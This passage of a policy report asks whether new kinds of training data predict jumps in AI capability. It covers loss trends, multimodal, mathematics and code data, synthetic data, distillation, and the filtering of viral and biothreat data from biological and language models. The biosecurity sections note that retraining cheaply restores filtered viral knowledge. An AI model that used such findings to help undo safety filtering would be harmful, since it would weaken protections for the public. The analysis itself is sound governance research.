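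The dates do not fit the reasoning explanation perfectly, because Epoch AI puts the break on its index five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. In between, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0, compared with 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April. None of the three was a reasoning model. Better data might have contributed, but the confidence intervals for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo overlap, and a break fitted to so few models could easily be several months off.

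Developers also seem to have sped up at different times. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's alone, and that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025, when it got the same speed-up from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had got earlier. This would count against a new public dataset as the cause, since both companies could have used one straight away. It would not rule out private data that each company collected at a different time.

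Reasoning training cannot be classed purely as a change of method, because it also needs new problems for the model to practise on. No published comparison changes the training method while holding the problems fixed, or the reverse, so the share of the 2024 acceleration that came from data is unknown.

### OpenAI's falling loss

The second break is in pretraining, where data might seem a more likely cause. In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, this test is appealing because the company knows its internal code is not public, so models are unlikely to have memorised it.

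Cotra and Denain found the sevenfold speed-up for METR by fitting two straight lines to this series. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which means perplexity fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14% a year. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of about four to ten.

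Nine months on the steeper line would put a model 0.10 below the old trend. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, that is a jump of about 4.6 years. The old trend was nearly flat, so even a small improvement looks like many years of progress. According to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own capability index.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation for the much faster fall in loss that needs no new kind of data. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to when the faster decline began, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research all at once and then used spare compute for several larger runs. The data fit this account reasonably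 well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, and that the decline resumed with GPT-5.3.

Two years of research could include much work on data. The test sample is computer code, so adding more or better code to the training mix would lower this loss even if the model learned less about other subjects. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. OpenAI has not published the mix for any of these models, so outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered.

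The measurement could also explain part of the break. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. The newer tokenizer usually splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, GPT-4o's loss would look too high compared with GPT-4's, which would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later speed-up. The test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

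According to Techkoll, METR suggests that loss and capability moved differently because models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, a skill that can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly moves. If so, OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from longer reasoning and its recent progress more from pretraining, which would explain why the capability indexes rose steadily throughout. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The two companies use different test data, so their losses cannot be compared directly.

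Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. That would show whether the 2026 models are better than expected from their compute alone, but not how much of any improvement came from the data and how much from the training method. To find that out, OpenAI would have to train models with its old method on the new data and with its new method on the old data. Patel and Han (2026) used this design for much smaller models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

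Some methods save more compute in larger runs, which makes it even harder to tell how much of a jump came from data. In an invented example from Davidson, the saving grows from a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP to 4 at 10^25. A company that adopted such a method early and scaled up later would see a sudden gain without any new method or data at that point. The published evidence supports a jump in OpenAI's pretraining loss, but includes no estimate of how much of it came from data.

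### Testing a data flag

A data trigger doesn't have to explain jumps. It could still be useful if new data reliably came before them, in the way that a barometer is useful without causing storms. Three numbers describe how well such a flag works:

precision = flagged models that jumped ÷ all flagged models

recall = flagged models that jumped ÷ all models that jumped

base rate = models that jumped ÷ all models

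Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 200 models and 10 of them show a sudden jump, a base rate of 5%. A compute threshold flags 40 models, including 6 that jump. A data rule flags 60, including 7 that jump. The two rules overlap on 15 models, including 4 that jump.

| Rule | Models flagged | Jumps caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every model | 200 | 10 | 5% | 100% |
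| Compute | 40 | 6 | 15% | 60% |
| Data | 60 | 7 | 12% | 70% |
| Compute or data | 85 | 9 | 11% | 90% |

The data rule looks reasonable on its own, but a legislature that already has a compute threshold needs to know what the rule would add. Here it adds 45 models, of which 3 jump, or one in 15. Of all 160 models that the compute threshold missed, only 4 jump, or one in 40. The data rule therefore selects riskier models, but 42 of the 45 extra developers would do paperwork for models that don't jump. That might be acceptable for a short notification, but much less so for a full audit.

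Precision also falls quickly when jumps are rare. The data rule in the example catches 70% of jumps and wrongly flags 28% of other models. If those rates held but only 1% of models jumped, a rule applied to 1,000 models would catch 7 of 10 jumps and wrongly flag about 276 models, so only 2.5% of the flagged models would have jumped.

Nobody has run this test on real models, and there are very few past jumps to run it on. Epoch AI's index has one clear break for the whole industry, or one each for OpenAI and Anthropic if nostalgebraist is right. Even with the 10 jumps in the example, a measured recall of 70% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 93%. Researchers could get more cases by looking for jumps in individual skills, such as chemistry or hacking, but examining more skills would also produce more false jumps by chance.

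The public record is also biased. Developers have much more reason to write about a new dataset that greatly improved a model than about one that made no difference. In the example, 53 of the 60 flagged models did not jump. If developers publicised all 7 successes but only 10 of the 53 failures, an outside researcher would count 17 changes of data and calculate a precision of 41% instead of 12%. Secrecy can bias the record in the opposite direction, because a company may not disclose its most valuable data. The Pile's poor scores in Patel and Han's experiment are a rare published example of new and varied data that failed to help on general tests.

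Almost every model trains on something its predecessor did not, so a researcher who starts from a model whose capabilities jumped can almost always find a new dataset to credit. A fair test would define the reference corpus, the novelty score and the size of a jump in advance, then record whether each model's data counts as novel before its results came in. Developers test many datasets that they never use or write about. A regulator with confidential access to records of these tests could count the new datasets that produced no jump as well as those that did, which no outside researcher can do today.

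## New modalities and scientific corpora

Outsiders who lack developers' confidential records can still learn from published experiments in which researchers added or removed one kind of data and measured what changed. These experiments give a regulator some idea of which abilities a new kind of data tends to improve, but a much weaker idea of how large the improvement will be.

### Images and speech

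OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave exam scores for the model with and without vision. Both versions scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam. On the quantitative section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, the version with vision scored 163 out of 170 and the other scored 157. In two school mathematics contests, the version with vision scored higher on the AMC 12 (60 out of 150, against 48) but lower on the AMC 10 (30 out of 150, against 36). Random guessing would earn an average of 30 on the AMC 10. OpenAI did not explain how it trained either version, so we can't tell from these scores whether learning from images improved the model's reasoning about text.

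*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of models that differed only in whether they received images. Both models in a pair trained on 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents, but for one of them the images were replaced with blank padding of the same length. The pairs came in six sizes, up to a model that uses 3 billion parameters on each token.

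The images made almost no difference to how well the models predicted plain text. At equal compute, the two losses never differed by more than 0.13%, and average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also close. On text that came with images, blanking the images raised the loss by 3.4% at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% at the largest. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since a photograph of a dog makes its caption easier to predict.

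Wu and colleagues therefore also tested spatial reasoning from written descriptions alone. Throughout the largest model's training, the version with images kept a fairly steady lead at locating objects, navigating and planning moves. Its lead in geometry and physical common sense was less consistent. Some of what the model learned from pictures evidently carried over to text, mainly text about space. The smaller differences might not reappear if the training runs were repeated.

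A new modality can also make a model worse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), by Aghajanyan and others, compared models trained on two modalities with separate models trained on one each. The results fit a formula of this form:

joint loss = average of the separate losses − S + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

S is a fixed benefit from learning the two modalities together. The last two terms are the penalty from making them compete for space in one model, and this penalty shrinks as the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 0.1, and that the penalty is 0.2 for a model with 1 billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size. The second modality then hurts models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and helps larger ones. The paper calls this threshold the competition barrier. For speech and text,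 the researchers predicted where the barrier would be and then trained a 30-billion-parameter model that crossed it.

*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that the formula guarantees a barrier exists. If S is a positive constant and the penalties shrink towards zero, the benefit must eventually exceed them. The speech result is real evidence, but predictions for other pairs of modalities depend on the formula being right. A regulator who tested a new modality only in small models could still get the direction of the effect wrong.

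Larger studies have not found a sudden change when models learn from images. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models with 300 million to 4 billion parameters on images and text. The average loss fell in proportion to C^−0.049, where C is training compute, compared with C^−0.048 for the text-only GPT-3. In both cases, ten times the compute lowers the loss by just under 11%. However, all of their training mixtures included images, so the comparison with text-only models relies on other researchers' results with different data.

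Language seems to help vision more than vision helps language. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that raising the share of language data from 0% to 80%, with the amount of visual data fixed, steadily improved every measure of visual understanding. It also reports that learning to generate images left the models' other abilities unchanged. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that extra text improved image generation, and that varied pretraining prepared models to answer questions about images better than additional data made for that task did. A rule triggered by any new modality would ignore this difference and flag a language developer's first use of images, although the best-controlled experiment found almost no effect on general language ability.

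### Video and robot data

Video training has produced broader abilities, though still visual ones. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues gave Google's video generator Veo 3 an image and a written instruction, then checked whether the resulting clip solved a visual task. Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges and find routes through mazes, although Google had built it to make videos. It solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, while its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%.

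Google has not published what changed between the two models. More video, better captions, a larger model or a new method could each explain the gain. A language model also rewrites users' prompts before Veo receives them and may have solved some of the puzzles itself.

Robotics offers a cleaner test because one project measured the effect of removing a single dataset. Open X-Embodiment (2023), a collaboration of robotics laboratories, pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Google's RT-2 model, whose robot data came from one kind, succeeded at 27% of tasks that required skills missing from that data but present in another robot's recordings. Training on the pooled data raised the success rate to 76%, but only to 43% when the researchers left out the dataset containing those skills. About two-thirds of the gain therefore depended on that dataset, and anyone who knew its contents could have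 guessed which tasks would improve.

How much a model gains from robot data may also depend on its size. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist reported training on 270,000 hours of recordings. It said its 1-billion-parameter models eventually stopped absorbing new data, while its 7-billion-parameter models kept improving. The company is describing its own product, but the finding resembles the competition barrier between speech and text.

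### Mathematics and scientific papers

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports the best-known large gain from specialised text. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues at Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, on another 26 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They kept the formulas, which ordinary web cleaning often destroys. The resulting model, Minerva, scored 33.6% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, up from PaLM's 8.8%. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the score rose only from 56.5% to 58.8%.

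PaLM had originally trained on 780 billion tokens, so the extra training added about 3% to its compute. This training nearly quadrupled the MATH score but would hardly have counted toward a compute threshold. A data trigger for mathematics would have flagged it, but would not have indicated that one mathematics test score would rise by 25 points and another by two.

In 2024, Shao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath. They collected 120 billion tokens of mathematical pages from Common Crawl and used them, with code and other text, to train a 7-billion-parameter model further. The model scored 36.2% on MATH, slightly above Minerva, which had 77 times as many parameters. They also trained models on research papers from an online repository, but scores on their mathematics tests did not notably improve and sometimes fell. They had not tested papers in larger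 models or in combination with other data, and papers made up a large part of Minerva's successful mixture. Still, a regulator ranking the two sources by danger might well have put the research papers first.

Meta trained Galactica in 2022 on a curated scientific corpus of 106 billion tokens, including 48 million papers, and repeated the corpus about four times. The largest version scored 20.4% on MATH, more than double PaLM's score, with less than a quarter of the parameters. The corpus taught the model scientific facts and the style of scientific writing but did not make it reliable. Users of the public demo soon found that it wrote fluent, authoritative-sounding falsehoods, and Meta withdrew the demo after three days.

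*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an undated essay, offers an explanation for the difference between mathematics and the rest of science. A proof or worked solution contains most of the reasoning that produced it, and a computer can often check it, so developers can generate more of this data. The essay cites Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers accumulated up to a trillion tokens of mathematical data, some of it synthetic. A scientific paper leaves out most of the failed experiments, measurements and discussions behind it. On this view, laboratory logs could add more to a model than a far larger set of papers.

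The essay goes too far when it says there are no notable signs that models generalise beyond the tasks in their data. The spatial gains from images and Veo 3's maze solving are small counterexamples. The essay's more modest claim, that gaps in ability tend to follow gaps in data, fits the mathematics results well.

### Code, and when to add it

Code is the main candidate for a specialised data source that improves performance well outside its own field. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su et al., 2024) compared models of up to 2.8 billion parameters trained with and without code. Adding code produced relative gains over text-only training of up to 8.2% in natural-language reasoning and 4.2% in general knowledge. Programming performance improved far more, rising twelvefold.

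Developers increasingly save specialised data for a stage between pretraining and post-training, often called midtraining. Liu, Neubig and Xiong tested this with small models in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). They found the largest benefits in mathematics and code, whose format differs most from ordinary web text. For code, the timing of the specialised data mattered more than its share of the mixture, and introducing it earlier helped more. Two developers could therefore report the same files in the same proportions but get different results because they introduced the data at different times.

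### Biological sequences

Models trained on protein and DNA data can do things that ordinary text models could not. EvolutionaryScale used ESM3 to design a working fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 can estimate which mutations in a human breast-cancer gene are harmful without being trained for that task.

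EvolutionaryScale deliberately removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of the public version of ESM3. The Arc Institute did the same for Evo 2 with the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) cites both models' weak results on viral tasks as early evidence that such data matters. The evidence for Evo 2 is incomplete because nobody has trained an otherwise identical model with the viruses included.

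Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, ran the missing kind of comparison on a different family of protein models. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins, on about 315 billion tokens each. In one test, they had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein and correlated the rankings with laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect.

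For non-viral proteins, going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation by 0.23 whether or not the training data included viruses. For viral proteins, it raised the correlation by 0.196 in models trained on all the data and by 0.071 in models trained without viral data. Filtering therefore harmed performance almost entirely on viral proteins.

The size of filtering's effect was much harder to foresee. On the mutation test, filtering had no statistically significant effect on models with 150 million parameters or fewer. At 3 billion parameters it lowered the correlation by 0.124, so tests on small models alone would have missed the effect. Even the largest of these models took only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP to train, well below the 10^23 threshold that the American executive order set for biological models.

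The category was also broader than the group of viruses that filtering mainly affected. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences, and were the only family in which the mutation test showed a clear loss. The unfiltered models had learned retroviruses best, so performance on that family had the most room to fall.

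Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost ability. This took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about $80 of computing time. The American biological compute threshold is roughly 4,000 times higher, so no plausible compute trigger would catch this retraining.

### Protein data inside general models

General-purpose models may now rival specialised ones on some protein tasks. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins from bacteria and archaea, and had each model predict the next amino acid, the unit from which proteins are built. Tu then repeated the test with the amino acids shuffled, so that the difference in accuracy would reflect knowledge of real sequences.

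Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones, a gap of 45 points. The best open protein model in the test had a gap of 32.5 points. OpenAI's and Google's models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, had gaps of at most three points. Claude's lead is unlikely to come from papers about these proteins, since no family in the test had more than three. The latest Claude models also did better on families with more known sequences, as protein models do, and could predict proteins first published in August 2026. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained these models on large numbers of protein sequences.

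If so, this is a narrow gain that general measures would miss. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available, yet it shows almost none of this ability. The gap also grew from 15 points with Fable 5.1 to 45 with Fable 5.2. Neither general capability nor training compute would have revealed which company's model had the ability. A report that the developer had added a protein database would have suggested the right test. But predicting bacterial proteins is a long way from designing a pathogen, and the result alone doesn't show that Claude became more dangerous.

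### Removing biology from text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did a similar filtering experiment with ordinary text. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with or without documents about potentially dangerous biology. When they removed documents, they repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total the same. Every model therefore used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a regulator could not have told them apart by compute alone.

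The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The researchers then tested knowledge related to biological weapons with a public set of fairly harmless multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so they dropped questions that models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on another version, in which the model rated each answer separately. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated subjects, common sense or reading.

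This is the clearest evidence from language models that data can determine whether a model has a particular kind of hazardous knowledge. However, the filtered models could still answer the questions when the researchers gave them a relevant passage, so web search might make up for the missing training data. The tests also covered factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attack would require.

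Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works better against precise facts, which a model learns from relatively few documents, than against general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data. A data trigger would probably have the same limit. It could cover virology papers, but not the data from which a model learns to deceive, because that data isn't confined to an identifiable corpus.

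The filtered language models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge much better than models that had received safety training only afterwards. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if a suitable dataset already existed. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the dataset may be the main obstacle, since building the test questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000. If they are right, controlling access to data could do more to keep the knowledge from being restored than controlling the compute for further training.

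### Biosecurity data levels

A proposal published in the journal *Science* in early 2026 would control data in this way. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed it, and that it would leave most biological data open. The technical paper by Bloomfield and colleagues sorts data into five levels according to what a model could learn from it:

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
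|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known forms |

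Level 0 would have no restrictions, and controls would tighten with each level. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would run their code inside a secure computing environment and take out only results that had passed a check. The rules would apply to newly created data because, as Axios puts it, high-risk data cannot be recalled once it reaches the open web.

The levels control who can use data, whereas a trigger puts duties on a model's developer, but both depend on the assumption that a model gains abilities closely related to the content of its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues state this assumption and call their categories hypotheses to be tested further. They rank measurements of what a virus does above plain genetic sequences because they consider biology too complex for traits to be predicted from sequences alone. They also acknowledge that several models already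 predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models do this well, dangerous abilities could come from level 1 data, much of which is already public.

Advocates of open science worry about delays in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a largely sympathetic essay, considers what might have happened if the levels had been in force in January 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, and vaccine developers were soon using early studies of how it entered human cells. Levels 3 and 4 might have covered many of those studies. The *Science* proposal would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. Automatically lifting restrictions for any new human virus would be faster, but it would also release the data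 when the pathogen was least understood.

Another objection is that a broad rule might remove too much useful data. National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the main way to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model is to exclude large amounts of data, while the most competitive systems rely on enormous general collections. The filtering experiments are somewhat reassuring, since neither found much harm to performance outside the removed subject. However, they used standard benchmarks and did not test whether the filtered models were less useful to vaccine researchers, who would be affected most.

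Governments could also restrict the tools and leave the data open. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework from NTI|bio, the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that would set access to each biological AI model according to its risk. This would avoid slowing the exchange of data in an outbreak, but it would do little about models that anyone can already download and train further.

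### Where a gain falls, and how large it is

The filtering experiments each removed one subject. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, compared the effects of eight kinds of data across 52 public language models, with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They started from a standard scaling law:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. A larger β means that loss falls faster as data is added. The usual law has one β for each test, whatever the data contains. Hamidieh and colleagues let β vary with the shares of code, mathematics, books, science and other material in the training mixture.

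The difference was large for programming. On the HumanEval test, β was 0.45 for one full mixture and 0.18 for the same mixture without code. Ten times more data would remove about 65% of the reducible loss in the first case and 34% in the second. Across all the models, parameter and token counts explained 41% of the variation on HumanEval and 20% on a second programming test. Adding the data shares raised these figures to 92% and 88%.

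This is the best evidence so far that data composition helps predict capability in ways that compute does not. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a compute threshold uses even less information than the simpler law, which includes N and D separately. The result partly reflects the sample, though. Thirty of the 52 models came from a project whose developers had deliberately removed code, mathematics or other sources from some mixtures, which made the effect of those sources unusually easy to see. The relationships are also correlations. To check them, the researchers trained new models on the mixtures that their formula rated best and worst, and the formula's ranking was correct.

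Mathematical data had a stronger association with programming scores than code itself did, and books and encyclopedias seemed to slow progress on programming. Some kinds of data helped more in combination, with the strongest interaction between code and science. A scientific corpus could therefore help a developer that already trains on code much more than one that doesn't.

Hamidieh and colleagues could estimate these effects because many earlier models had trained on each kind of data in different amounts. No earlier models have trained on a new modality, so the method cannot be used to estimate how much it will add. A novelty trigger would be needed most for datasets with little precedent, and the effects of those datasets are the hardest to predict.

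*Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a chapter of the National Academies report, describes biological data as the leading indicator of new AI capabilities in the field. The experiments support this if it means that new training data indicates which abilities to test. Training on viral proteins affected performance on viral proteins, and training on robot recordings affected the skills shown in them. Gains ranged from zero to a twelvefold rise in programming performance, and varied with model size, the rest of the training mixture and the choice of test. A notice that a developer is about to add virology data would give a regulator good reason to schedule a virology evaluation, but too little information to decide in advance how strictly to regulate the model.

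## Synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement-learning environments

Developers also make training data. They have a model rewrite or compose text, train a small model on a stronger model's outputs, or let a model attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well. Each method can change a model's abilities with little training compute, so synthetic data is an obvious target for a data trigger. But some of this data does not exist until training begins, and nearly every leading developer now uses synthetic data.

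### Rephrased and generated text

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known early case. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained small models to write Python functions and improved the data in stages. With ordinary code, their 350-million-parameter model stopped improving at 12% on the HumanEval programming test. Keeping only the files that a classifier rated as educational raised the score to 18%, in less than half as many training steps. Adding textbooks written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 raised it to 20%. Fine-tuning on 180 million tokens of synthetic exercises then raised it to 45%. The same exercises raised the score of a larger model, phi-1, from 29% to 51%.

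Each exercise describes a function and asks for the code, the same format as HumanEval. The researchers checked for exercises that resembled the test problems, but some of the gain probably comes from training on that format.

Training phi-1 took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. GPT-3.5 generated roughly 1.1 billion tokens of its training data, and if GPT-3.5 has the 175 billion parameters that Gunasekar and colleagues list, generating them took about as much compute as training phi-1. Counting only the training compute would then miss about half of the total.

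By 2024 the approach had grown a thousandfold. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Synthetic text made up 40% of the training tokens and rewritten web pages another 15%. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, which would be about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

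Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o, which its developers call its teacher, on GPQA (56% against 51%) and MATH (80% against 75%). A student model can outperform its teacher when the developer checks the teacher's outputs. If 60% of a teacher's programs work, a developer can run them all, discard the failures and train only on programs that pass their tests. Microsoft ran generated code in this way, and for questions without a reliable answer it used the most common answer from several attempts.

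The gains came with a loss of factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3% and GPT-4o 39%. Microsoft also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone. It scored 12 points higher than the previous phi model on HumanEval but 15 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

The phi models changed several things at once. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) used one fixed training procedure to train more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of web pages and text generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. They then measured loss on varied English text.

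| Training data | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased web pages only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased pages, two-thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, at large data budgets |
| Generated textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. Text generated by an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from a 3-billion one, but text from a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion model's, and was worse for one style of rephrasing.

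The speed-up doesn't count the compute used to generate the synthetic text. Training a 1-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 10^9 FLOP per token. A 7-billion-parameter generator uses about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP to write a token and about as much again to read the original. If a third of the training tokens are rephrased, generation adds about 9 × 10^9 FLOP per training token, which raises the total compute per token to about 2.6 times that of training alone. A five- to tenfold speed-up then becomes two- to fourfold. For a 70-billion-parameter student, generating the same text would add only about 2% to training compute, but Kang and colleagues' projections suggest that larger models also benefit less from synthetic data.

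Their baseline was unfiltered web text, so good filtering might deliver part of the same gain. Even so, the result complicates the earlier objection that overlap measures would rate a reworded textbook as almost entirely new. Rewording adds few facts, but mixing in the right proportion of reworded text can make training considerably more efficient, so flagging such text might be less of a mistake than it looks.

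### Model collapse

Regulators would have less reason to monitor synthetic data if it reliably damaged models. Shumailov and others (2024) warned of model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes this as a gradual decline in models trained repeatedly on their own outputs, caused mainly by a progressive loss of information about the real data.

When each generation of a model is trained on the previous generation's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a fact, and that each generation produces 1,000 documents to train the next. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Once the fact is missing, later generations cannot recover it.

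That argument assumes each generation's output replaces the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur when developers keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. In the example, the original document would remain in every generation's training data. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which models trained on too much accumulated synthetic data still did worse than models trained on real data alone.

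Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic data. Rephrased text caused no decline in performance, while mixtures containing textbook-style synthetic text showed some of the damage that the theory of model collapse predicts. Since developers can keep their real data and choose the mixture, a regulator shouldn't rely on model collapse to limit what they gain from synthetic data.

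### Learning from a teacher

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, and it takes two forms. In the first, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which gives it more information than the single token the teacher would have picked. In the second, the student trains on text the teacher generated, which is usually all an outsider can get.

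Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the most informative published case of distilling reasoning. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of its reasoning model R1 attempt problems several times and kept only the correct solutions, about 600,000 in all. It added 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other tasks, then fine-tuned smaller open models on the whole set. One with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

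The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them for two or three passes takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the European threshold. Creating the dataset took 5,000 GPU hours, worth about $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Their grader judged only 54% of Gemini's solutions correct, so the model apparently learned how to work through problems more than specific answers.

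| 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's ordinary chat version | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| After DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| After 1,000 examples from Gemini (s1) | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| s1, made to reason for longer | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| After 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |

These scores are not perfectly comparable, because Muennighoff and colleagues started from the chat version and DeepSeek from the base model, and the two teams sampled answers differently. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, of which the ordinary version solved 8, s1 solved 15, and s1 with longer reasoning solved 17.

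s1 solved those last two problems because the researchers made it reason for longer, not because of its data. Whenever it was about to stop reasoning, they inserted the word "Wait" and it continued. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that scores rise with longer reasoning mainly because answers at the low end are cut short, and that the rise appears whether or not a model has learned from a teacher. This critique covers only the link between reasoning length and score, and does not explain the rise from 8 problems to 15.

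Muennighoff and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of the data. They kept the training method and the number of examples fixed and changed only how they chose the questions. Choosing them at random, by the length of the reasoning, or for variety alone lowered the AIME score by about 30 points on average. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000. A rule that exempted small datasets would miss this set of 1,000, but removing the exemption would bring student projects under the rule.

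### Scored attempts

A reinforcement-learning environment consists of tasks, a setting in which the model acts, and an automatic way to score the results. For mathematics, it can be as simple as a list of problems with their answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, learned to reason this way, without any worked examples.

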